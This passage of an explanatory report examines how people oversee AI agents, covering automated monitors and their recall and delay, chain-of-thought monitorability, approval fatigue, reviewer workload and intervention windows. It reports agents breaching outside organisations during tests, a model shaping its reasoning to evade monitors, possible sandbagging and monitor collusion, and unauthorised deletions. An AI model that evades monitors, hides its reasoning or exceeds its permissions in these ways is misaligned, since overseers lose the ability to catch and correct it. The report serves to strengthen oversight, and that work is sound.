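The firm could add a second model that rechecks the alerts before anyone sees them. If it discarded 95% of the false alarms but also one in five real alerts, reviewers would receive about 31 alerts a day, roughly three hours of work. Recall would fall from 80% to 64%, and if nothing else changed, the chance of catching a harmful session in time would fall from 24% to 19%. But with a shorter queue, reviewers could look at each alert sooner. If they finished 60% of reviews in time instead of 30%, the chance would rise to 38%.

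Whether such a filter helps therefore depends on how much time it saves and how many real alerts it removes. A firm that measures only the reviewers' workload will consider every filter a success.

### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how they monitor the agents they use internally. At OpenAI, one of its most capable models reviewed 99.9% of agent traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the remainder, less than 0.1%, was mainly in bespoke or local set-ups. A 30-minute delay is short for an audit but slow for an intervention, because an agent that takes ten actions a minute could take 300 more in that time. Help Net Security points out that a warning may come after someone has merged the agent's code into the main software.

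OpenAI has since built a new system, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have their half-hour to rule out a false alarm. Even if everyone meets these targets, the pause may come up to an hour after the system surfaces the concern, which may itself be some time after the agent acted.

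Running this system takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. This large overhead helps explain why firms monitor only a sample of activity. OpenAI nevertheless extended similar monitoring in September 2026 to all customer use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools.

In April 2026, Anthropic described a system that relied more on sampling. It had two monitors, both based on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. One read only what an agent wrote, including its reasoning, and the other also read what the agent received. For most of the company's internal users, the sampling rates were:

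| What the monitor read | Kind of traffic | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's output | Reasoning from the most common agent set-ups | All of it |
| The agent's output | Reasoning from other set-ups, with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Input and output | Actions in the most common agent set-ups | 25% |
| Input and output | Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Input and output | All traffic | A further 0.02% |

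The second monitor also examined everything that the first one flagged. Sampling 25% of actions covers more than the rate suggests, because sessions usually contain many actions and each new input normally includes the earlier ones. If a session has ten actions and the monitor samples each with a 25% chance, it will examine the session at least once in about 94% of cases. But it may not do so until long after a harmful action, and if that action is the last one, the monitor has only a 25% chance of sampling it.

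Anthropic reports recall in unusual detail. The output-only monitor flagged 96% to 97% of simulated sabotage attempts, but only 72% of single pieces of reasoning that researchers had produced by having a model play a malicious role. It also flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic, which would mean about 1,200 alerts a day at the invented firm. Letting the other monitor reason before giving a verdict raised its recall on one set of sabotage attempts from 70% to 93%, but also raised the share of ordinary traffic it flagged from 0.3% to 1%.

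To make the number of alerts manageable, Anthropic's second stage discarded 95% of the input-and-output monitor's flags and sent a researcher about 30 summaries a week. The company tested this stage by inserting five transcripts of staged attacks into a day's traffic, and four reached the end. This kind of test is useful, but with only five cases the true rate could be well below 80% or close to 100%. Anthropic also said it regularly changed the filters in this stage without measuring the effect on recall, much as the invented firm's engineer trims his alert rules.

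Anthropic acknowledged that the system didn't cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, and that a sufficiently aware model could in principle have predicted some of what it missed. It argued that these gaps were more like a fixed reduction in recall than a weakness its model would exploit, partly because the model didn't mention them when asked to guess the system's main weaknesses. The formula depends on the same assumption, that harm is no more likely in unmonitored activity than in monitored activity. The assumption may be reasonable for one model, but Anthropic would have to check it again for a more capable one.

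Because its monitoring did not cover evaluations, Anthropic took about three months to discover that its agents had been breaching outside organisations during tests. The breaches began in April, but Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts only on 23 July. It found the problem and stopped all its hacking evaluations that same day. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents. It had also built a classifier for evaluations that blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person.

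These figures are still not enough to fill in the formula for either company. An outsider would need the coverage, the share of staged attacks that a person eventually recognises, and the delay, all for the same kind of activity. Anthropic's April figures are most useful on recall, and OpenAI's are most useful on delay.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought. Reading it can help a monitor tell an honest mistake from sabotage when the agent's actions would look the same in both cases. It can also save time, because an agent may write down a plan before carrying it out, as many of the agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

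The method works only if the reasoning contains the relevant information and the monitor can understand it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this property monitorability and defines it as whether a monitor can predict something of interest about an agent's behaviour from the material available to it. The paper distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, which requires the written reasoning to reflect what the model computed. If an agent doing long multiplication leaves the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its written reasoning, that reasoning is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can fill in the step can still follow it.

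The group works at OpenAI, which uses these evaluations on its own models. One model performs a task, and a second model answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something about the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
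- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can measure separately, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

The results go into a score called g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies recall by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. This makes the score useful for comparing models, but a firm shouldn't choose a monitor by it. The invented firm's monitor, with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, would score about 0.80. Another with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% would score 0.81, but it would raise about 10,000 alerts a day instead of 508.

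### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", the company's previous leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and that those that saw both reasoning and actions also generally did worse. Monitors that saw only the actions did better, though OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to quirks of the tests.

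The main reason is that Astra writes less. Its chains of thought are shorter, more often empty, and more likely to omit the evidence that a monitor needs. The gap mostly closes when Astra writes as much as Sol, but not entirely. In one set of health questions, for example, researchers' changes to the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning didn't seem to depend on those changes.

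Astra also relies less on written reasoning. The system card reports AISI's estimates of the length of competition maths problems that each model can solve half the time without any written reasoning: 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra's result might be inflated if the model had seen some of the problems in training. But if the estimate is even roughly right, Astra can do much more than Sol without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to read.

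OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed instructions about their form or content in 61% of cases, compared with 16% for Sol. This is a bad sign for monitoring, because a model that can shape its reasoning might be able to leave out incriminating parts. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

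OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade, although monitorability also fell in tests where nobody had told it to hide anything. More reassuringly, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and it reports that Astra respects security limits more often than Sol does.

The evidence that Astra behaves better also comes partly from a monitor. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that its misbehaviour was harder to detect. Better behaviour probably explains much of the difference, because the serious category includes acts such as deleting stored data without permission, which a monitor can detect without reading any reasoning. The result is weaker evidence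 about subtler misbehaviour.

Recall therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of harm. In one test, a monitor that could see both reasoning and actions caught every successful attack on a decoy server. But OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed in an evaluation. The invented firm has an easier task than a laboratory trying to detect such underperformance. Sending a file to a stranger is a visible action, so if the firm's agents wrote out less of their reasoning, it would mainly lose early warning.

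Companies that use a model through its developer's interface may receive only summaries of the model's chain of thought. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing during long simulated hacking tasks. A monitor that relies on the summaries could therefore check every session and still have little to read in many of them.

Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain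 Astra's greater control over its reasoning, though it is still investigating the cause.

This was partly foreseeable. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers had co-authored a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now says it won't accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well outside training. It hasn't specified the limit in the system card, so outsiders can't yet hold it to that promise.

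### When training grades the reasoning

A developer can also damage monitorability by accident. Reinforcement learning uses a grader to decide which of the model's attempts to reward. If the grader sees the chain of thought and rewards reasoning that looks well behaved, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. The monitor would then raise fewer alerts, which the developer could easily mistake for an improvement.

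OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's chain of thought during training, but *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this happened in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the mistake through a new automated check. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, although it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic also found that it had trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, and traced this to several misconfigurations. Both companies had been trying to avoid the practice, so a policy against it is not enough, and someone also has to check what the grader receives.

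Firms that only adapt a model can make the same mistake. Suppose the invented firm retrains its agents and rewards them for sessions that raise no alerts. The firm wants them to learn to behave safely, but they might instead learn to write and act in ways that the monitor doesn't flag. When Anthropic added a monitor to its training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving its models a reason to evade it.

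### Is an automated monitor human oversight?

There is a reasonable case that monitoring by a model isn't human oversight. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity, and if a model examines 100,000 sessions while people see 31 alerts, the people are mostly looking at the monitor's work. The monitor may share the agent's blind spots. It could even cooperate with the agent, particularly if both are copies of the same model. Anthropic considered this possibility and thinks it unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they had chosen without relying on a model's scores, and found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. This is some evidence, but it covers only one company's models and a small part of what those models did.

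Without an automated monitor, an overseer would know even less about what the agents are doing. A night guard who relies on motion sensors is still guarding the building, and an automated monitor can likewise be part of human oversight, provided that people set its criteria, check what it misses and act on its alerts.

Setting the criteria means deciding which harms matter enough to interrupt someone. The second stage of Anthropic's system emphasised the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, which is probably why it didn't pass on two incidents, both flagged by the first stage, in which a model had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The company said it would have liked to see them. Somebody at the firm, not the monitor, has to decide how much a customer's deleted file matters compared with a leaked one, and revise that decision when the results are wrong.

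In OpenAI's arrangement, staff respond to alerts by deciding whether to pause an agent. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the action first and alerts a person afterwards, which makes it a control in Manheim and Homewood's terms. A control is useful for a transfer that takes ten seconds, because nothing else may be fast enough to stop it. But the firm shouldn't count transfers blocked by the classifier as catches by its reviewers.

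Checking for misses is the hardest of the three because missed sessions raise no alert. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions finds misses slowly when they are rare. At the invented firm, about 99,492 sessions a day raise no alert and only two of them are harmful, so someone who read 500 a day would find a harmful one about once every 100 days. Random reading is still worth doing, since it may turn up a kind of harm nobody thought to look for. But to measure recall in a reasonable time, the firm will need seeded errors, which are known faults placed among the real sessions.

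## Giving reviewers work they can do: approvals, workload and skill

Monitoring at the invented firm ends with a person who reads an alert or an approval request and decides what to do. Even a well-trained, conscientious reviewer may stop reviewing properly, sometimes within an hour. She may trust the system too much, tire of approving things, start her review from the agent's own explanation, or lose the skill the job requires. These problems often occur together but need different remedies.

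### Following wrong advice

The experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, which the EDPS cites as evidence of automation bias, gives an idea of how strong the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues ran it. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of the mammograms correctly:

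| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was wrong. The numbers may not apply in a hospital, because the researchers invented the suggestions and a real product that was wrong this often might not stay in use for long. The table also doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

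A simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals did make that comparison. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, correct advice made them much more likely to reach the right answer, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without help. The review also reports that people defer to a system more when its answer is harder to check. Designers can often make checking easier. If a reviewer at the invented firm has to search three databases to find out who owns an email address, she will probably defer to the agent more often than if the owner's name appears on her screen.

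People can also trust a system too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Many of the physicians with the model apparently had access to better advice but didn't benefit from it.

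A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, however, cites a later randomised trial in which a model modestly improved physicians' performance. It also cites other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians are also trained in AI or work with it more collaboratively.

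So telling reviewers to be more sceptical isn't enough, since they may just reject more good advice. They have to be able to tell which cases deserve scepticism. These studies also mostly measure average accuracy, but an overseer's main job is to catch the occasional case that would do serious harm. A reviewer could improve average accuracy and still miss most of those cases.

### Approving without looking

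Approval fatigue sets in when a person who has to approve one action after another gradually stops paying attention. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic, which sell agents, have identified it as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause it.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This comparison is suggestive at best, since most commands are harmless and a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently.

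Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company running the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

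One reason for caution is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Another is that Anthropic was using the results to support a product that replaces most of these requests with an automated check. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest, so the drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who they were rather than how tired they were.

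Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early also approved it. Giving reviewers fewer requests may stop them from getting worse, but to do the job well they also need to understand what they are approving and have a reason to care.

Outside the laboratory, many users turn off approval requests. Anthropic says that 62% of Claude Code users have either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. A system that asks for approval too often can therefore receive less oversight than one that asks rarely.

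Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers what they do. They surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026:

- 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions.
- 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.
- 20% logged or audited the agents' actions.

Approval was the most common safeguard, but 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, the figure was still 61%. Code review can't replace action approval, because an agent that reads a password file and sends it somewhere may leave no trace in the code it submits.

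Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most kinds of action with less scrutiny than other developers did.

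The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers, who don't represent all developers. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can also be sensible. It is more worrying that 21% said they often did this when an agent tried to read passwords or other sensitive files.

The problem predates AI agents and also occurs outside software. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims whose diagnosis didn't match the insurer's list of approved tests and treatments. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. According to the documents behind the report, they denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

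Cigna disputed this account. It said that the system used simple technology to check the codes on common, low-cost procedures and helped to pay doctors faster. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. The patient may still receive the bill, however. If the check is that simple, a doctor may not have much to add, but then the company shouldn't present the result as a doctor's judgment.

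### Starting from the agent's explanation

An explanation meant to help a reviewer judge a request can also lead her to accept the AI system's judgment in place of her own. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. They also cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Carlucci and colleagues raise the same concern about agents that explain the code they submit.

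*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis that helps explain the mixed results. It found that explanations help mainly when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a good reason to examine the system's output.

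Suppose an agent at the invented firm asks to send a file and explains that "this transfer is routine and complies with company policy". The reviewer would have to investigate the whole case to find out whether that's true, so the explanation saves her work only if she believes it without checking. It would be more useful for the agent to say that the customer asked for the file on Tuesday and link to the original email, because she could then find out in seconds if the explanation was wrong.

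Anthropic found something similar when it built the automated reviewer that now handles most of these requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's commentary or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the commentary so that an agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When its engineers put both back in, the reviewer did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users wanted. People may not respond as a language model does, but it seems worth testing whether they also judge better without this material.

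### Losing the skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on at any moment. But designers still expect them to take over when the machine fails, which is when the work is hardest. Better machines can make this worse, because they fail less often and so operators get fewer chances to practise.

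Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They distinguish experts who lose a skill from beginners who never acquire it. At the invented firm, a reviewer who answered customers for ten years before the agents arrived can probably recognise odd requests, but somebody hired last month to approve the agents' work may never learn to.

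The evidence cited for skill loss is more tentative than the evidence for automation bias. Some of it is people's own reports that they find it hard to stay engaged. It also includes a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That may be a sign of less mental effort, but it doesn't show that those people later became worse at finding mistakes.

In Spatola's own research, people whose systems gave them direct answers came to rely on them more over time than people whose systems supported their deliberation. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people less able to notice even obvious errors. This could reflect a habit rather than a lost skill, since people may still know how to do a task but no longer bother.

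A firm can distinguish the two by giving a reviewer some cases without the system. If she handles them well but misses the same problems when an agent presents them, she has kept the skill and needs a better way of working. If she also fails on her own, she needs practice or training. The firm should do this soon after introducing the agents, while it can still find out how well its staff did without them.

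### How many reviewers the work needs

None of these problems is likely to improve if reviewers don't have enough time. Suppose the invented firm now holds risky actions until a reviewer releases them, and one reviewer receives 40 requests an hour. That leaves her 90 seconds for each. To judge a request properly, she has to open the file, identify the recipient and check what the customer asked for, which takes four minutes. The firm therefore needs:

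40 requests × 4 minutes = 160 minutes of work per hour

160 ÷ 60 ≈ 2.7 reviewers

This assumes that reviewers work without a pause. If each can do careful work for 45 minutes of every hour, the firm needs about 3.6 reviewers, which means four at a time. Covering the whole week in eight-hour shifts would take 84 shifts, or about 17 people working five shifts each, without allowing for illness or holidays. Even four reviewers would fall behind in an hour with 60 requests, which would bring 240 minutes of work when they can do only 180.

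With a single reviewer, the firm has two bad options. She can review 15 requests an hour properly and leave 25 waiting, or review all 40 and give each one less than half the time it needs. A manager who looks only at the length of the queue will prefer the second option.

The calculation depends heavily on the four-minute figure. To estimate it, the firm should give some reviewers cases with known answers and no time limit, and measure how long they need to decide correctly. It shouldn't take the figure from its logs, since they show how long reviewers spend under the current pressure.

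Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring the logs for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when requests become more complicated. Either pattern could mean that a reviewer has stopped looking closely or has become better at the job. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, if the firm requires four minutes per request, some reviewers will leave the window open that long and then approve the request.

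### Fewer requests, better chosen

The firm can hire more reviewers or send them fewer requests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated reviewers who become less reliable as their workload grows. Beyond a certain point, sending them more requests let more dangerous actions through. This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show where that point lies for real people.

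A sensible way to reduce the number is to sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic's apps let users set each kind of action to go ahead, require approval or be blocked, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains. The invented firm might divide its 40 hourly requests like this:

| What the agent wants to do | Requests per hour | What happens |
|---|---|---|
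| Correct a customer's contact details | 21 | It goes ahead. The firm keeps the old details, and someone audits a sample |
| Send a customer their own record at a verified address | 10 | It goes ahead |
| Send one customer's record to an unverified address | 8 | It waits for a reviewer |
| Send several customers' records outside the firm | 1 | A permission limit blocks it |

Eight requests take 32 minutes, so one reviewer can easily handle them. But the firm now depends on having sorted the actions correctly. If a thief can persuade an agent to change a customer's address and then mark the new one as verified, he will receive the customer's record without any reviewer seeing it, because each action looked harmless on its own. The person who draws up the table should check combinations of actions as well as single ones.

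Another option is to ask reviewers to approve larger pieces of work. Claude Code has a mode in which the user reviews and edits the agent's whole plan before the agent starts. A plan shows the purpose of each step, which a series of isolated commands may not. But approving a plan controls the agent only if something later checks that its actions match the plan.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. For example, a reviewer could check five changes to one customer's account at once. This differs from the batching that weakens oversight, in which a reviewer approves dozens of unrelated requests with one click. Wu and colleagues found some support for showing changes clearly in a survey of developers. Those who inspected a before-and-after comparison of the code were less likely to approve several sensitive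 kinds of action without close review. They may have been more careful to begin with, so the survey doesn't show that the display caused the difference.

Designers can also have reviewers do more than approve or reject a request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Amazon product for building agents that has two kinds of human check. In one, a person confirms a proposed action. In the other, the agent hands over control so the person can change the details or add information. The second check takes longer, but it is harder to complete without reading the request.

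### Judging before seeing the answer

To reduce anchoring, a firm can have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment, and note that it also leaves a record of when and how the reviewer and the agent disagreed. A radiologist can do this fairly easily by reading the scan first. It is harder with an agent that has taken 300 steps, because the reviewer can't repeat the whole task to form an opinion.

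She can still make her own decision on the part that matters before seeing the agent's. At the invented firm, the screen might first show only the customer's original message, and she would enter the address where any file should go. The screen would then show the address the agent chose. If the two differ, she has a specific reason to investigate. This would add perhaps half a minute to each request, which is reasonable at eight requests an hour but would be hard to sustain at 40.

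The reviewer's information must also be independent of the agent. If the agent misunderstood the customer's message when summarizing it, she may base her own view on that misunderstanding. The firm should give her the message itself from its mail system, and the address's owner from its customer database. She can read the agent's explanation once she has formed a view to compare it with.

Spatola's findings suggest giving reviewers tools that help them think rather than supply the answer. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking reviewers questions at important moments, such as what evidence would change their minds. These questions may work well at first, but reviewers could easily learn to type the same reply every time. A question with a different correct answer in each case, such as where the file should go, is harder to answer by habit.

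### Breaks, practice and a job worth doing

Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to limit how many requests a person answers in a row, but it didn't test whether breaks restore attention. A firm could test this by comparing how well reviewers do at the end of a long session and after a break.

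Practice without the system is the most direct remedy for loss of skill. The invented firm could have each reviewer spend one shift in ten answering customers herself. If it needs 17 people for review, it would then need about 19. The practice should resemble the work she oversees, including the difficult cases, because resetting passwords won't teach her to recognise a suspicious transfer. These shifts would also give the firm some people who could keep a basic service running if it had to switch the agents off.

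Better scheduling won't help much if the job itself is miserable. Participants in the grading workshops by Faas and colleagues preferred to use their knowledge of the AI's weaknesses to find wrongly awarded points, or to make sure borderline cases were fair, rather than check every test. They also wanted to understand their responsibilities and discuss cases with colleagues. The researchers link these wishes to a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, sociable and manageable, and gives people skill and autonomy. They didn't test whether people in such jobs catch more errors, though it seems plausible. Such jobs would at least be easier to keep filled.

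Incentives also affect how well people review. Mitchell and colleagues advise separating reviewers from anyone who benefits when a request is approved, and dropping targets that reward volume. In the developer survey, half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed with this more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. The invented firm's training course on automation bias will probably achieve little if the firm praises the reviewer who clears the longest queue.

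### Who should carry the burden

Mitchell and colleagues think that developers should treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of agents. They also warn of a possible feedback loop. Companies often train models on people's approval, and a tired reviewer will approve a confident summary that a rested reviewer would question. The model may then learn to write more confident summaries, which encourage less careful review. Each step is believable, but they describe the full loop as a risk, not as something researchers have observed.

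Passi and Singh make a related argument in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two works aren't independent. The report's requirements for oversight (knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention) largely match what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. In the laboratory, agents sometimes appeared to complete a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A scientist who saw only the finished result could easily miss this.

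Passi and Singh therefore want companies that build agents and companies that use them to share the work of oversight with the individual user. Builders should make it easier to trace a result to the steps that produced it. Employers should provide time, authority and expertise, and set up independent review of failures. This answers part of Green's argument, since an organisation would find it harder to leave the blame with its front-line staff.

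It is unclear whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Some evidence suggests they will. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent acts, and that agents may improve faster than people can adjust. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't make up for it with more safeguards, and they tended to review the remaining requests less closely.

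### What the friction costs

The most serious objection to all these remedies is that they slow agents down. Passi and Singh concede that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automated reviewer submit about 25% more code changes. Those customers may have been more productive to begin with, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software, but constant interruptions probably do slow work down. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may also dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

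Anthropic's experiment strengthens the objection. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed. Together they would have caught 943 (89.6%), so the human check would have added very little. The testers did even worse on the commands the automated reviewer missed than on the rest, which suggests that the same cases were hard for both.

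This is a good argument against asking people to approve every routine command, but a weaker one against asking them about a few important commands. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the automated reviewer missed 17%. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not have meant it to overwrite the project's history. The user can settle that by saying what she wants, even if she is bad at spotting dangerous code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

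The disruption also depends on how many actions wait for approval. At the invented firm, eight requests an hour come to 192 a day, so at most about 0.2% of the 100,000 daily sessions would pause for a reviewer. The firm would have to decide whether these pauses count towards its limit on needless interruptions, which is 0.1% of harmless sessions. If they do, it could verify more addresses in advance or accept a higher limit. A few minutes' wait for one customer in 500 seems a small inconvenience compared with sending 4,000 people's records to a stranger, provided that the reviewer uses the time to check the request.

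## Making sure a person can stop the system in time

A reviewer can take as long as she needs to decide on an action that waits for her approval. But the invented firm lets its agents do most things without asking. When one makes a mistake, someone has to notice, decide what to do and stop the agent before it does lasting harm.

### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm. Human oversight can prevent the harm only if:

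time to detect + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < intervention window

Suppose that at three in the morning one of the firm's agents starts deleting customer records that it has wrongly classed as duplicates, at a rate of 20 a minute. The firm can recover a deleted record at first, but a scheduled clean-up job erases it for good 15 minutes later. The window is therefore 15 minutes. The monitor takes 2 minutes to raise an alert, and the alert takes another 10 to reach the responder on call. She needs 5 minutes to decide, and the stop takes 3 minutes to work:

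2 + 10 + 5 + 3 = 20 minutes

The alert was accurate, the responder answered it and made the right decision, and the agent stopped, but by then the firm had permanently lost 100 records. Each team may well have met its own target, so a firm that checks each step separately won't find the problem. Telling the responder to decide faster won't solve it either, because even an instant decision would cut the total time only to 15 minutes, which is when the first record is lost.

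### Gaining time

The firm could put a responder on the night shift, which might cut the 10 minutes to 2 and the total to 12. That would leave three minutes to spare. Changes to the system can leave more:

| Change | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the irreversible step: the clean-up job erases nothing until a person approves | The window stays open until someone acts | Reviewers have another queue of approvals |
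| Slow the system: the firm keeps deleted records for 24 hours | The window grows from 15 minutes to a day | Customers who want the firm to erase their data wait longer |
| Pause automatically: an alert suspends the agent and the clean-up job until a person lifts the pause | The pause takes effect after 5 minutes, before the responder has even seen the alert | False alarms interrupt harmless work |

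Keeping deleted records for a day is probably the best choice here, since it costs little and doesn't depend on anyone being alert. The firm could also slow the agent, which would reduce the harm without lengthening the window. If the agent could delete only one record a minute, the first would still disappear after 15 minutes, but the firm would lose about five records by minute 20 instead of 100.

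In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that follows a whole session and can automatically pause it and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. Looking at the whole session matters because agent tools have people approve single operations, while the harm often comes from the sequence, as Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. Deleting one duplicate is routine, but deleting 200 in ten minutes isn't, so the firm could set the pause to trigger on the total. The safeguard is weak if the person who can lift the pause also wants the agent to finish the task, because she may lift it without checking the session.

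### The agent that kept deleting email

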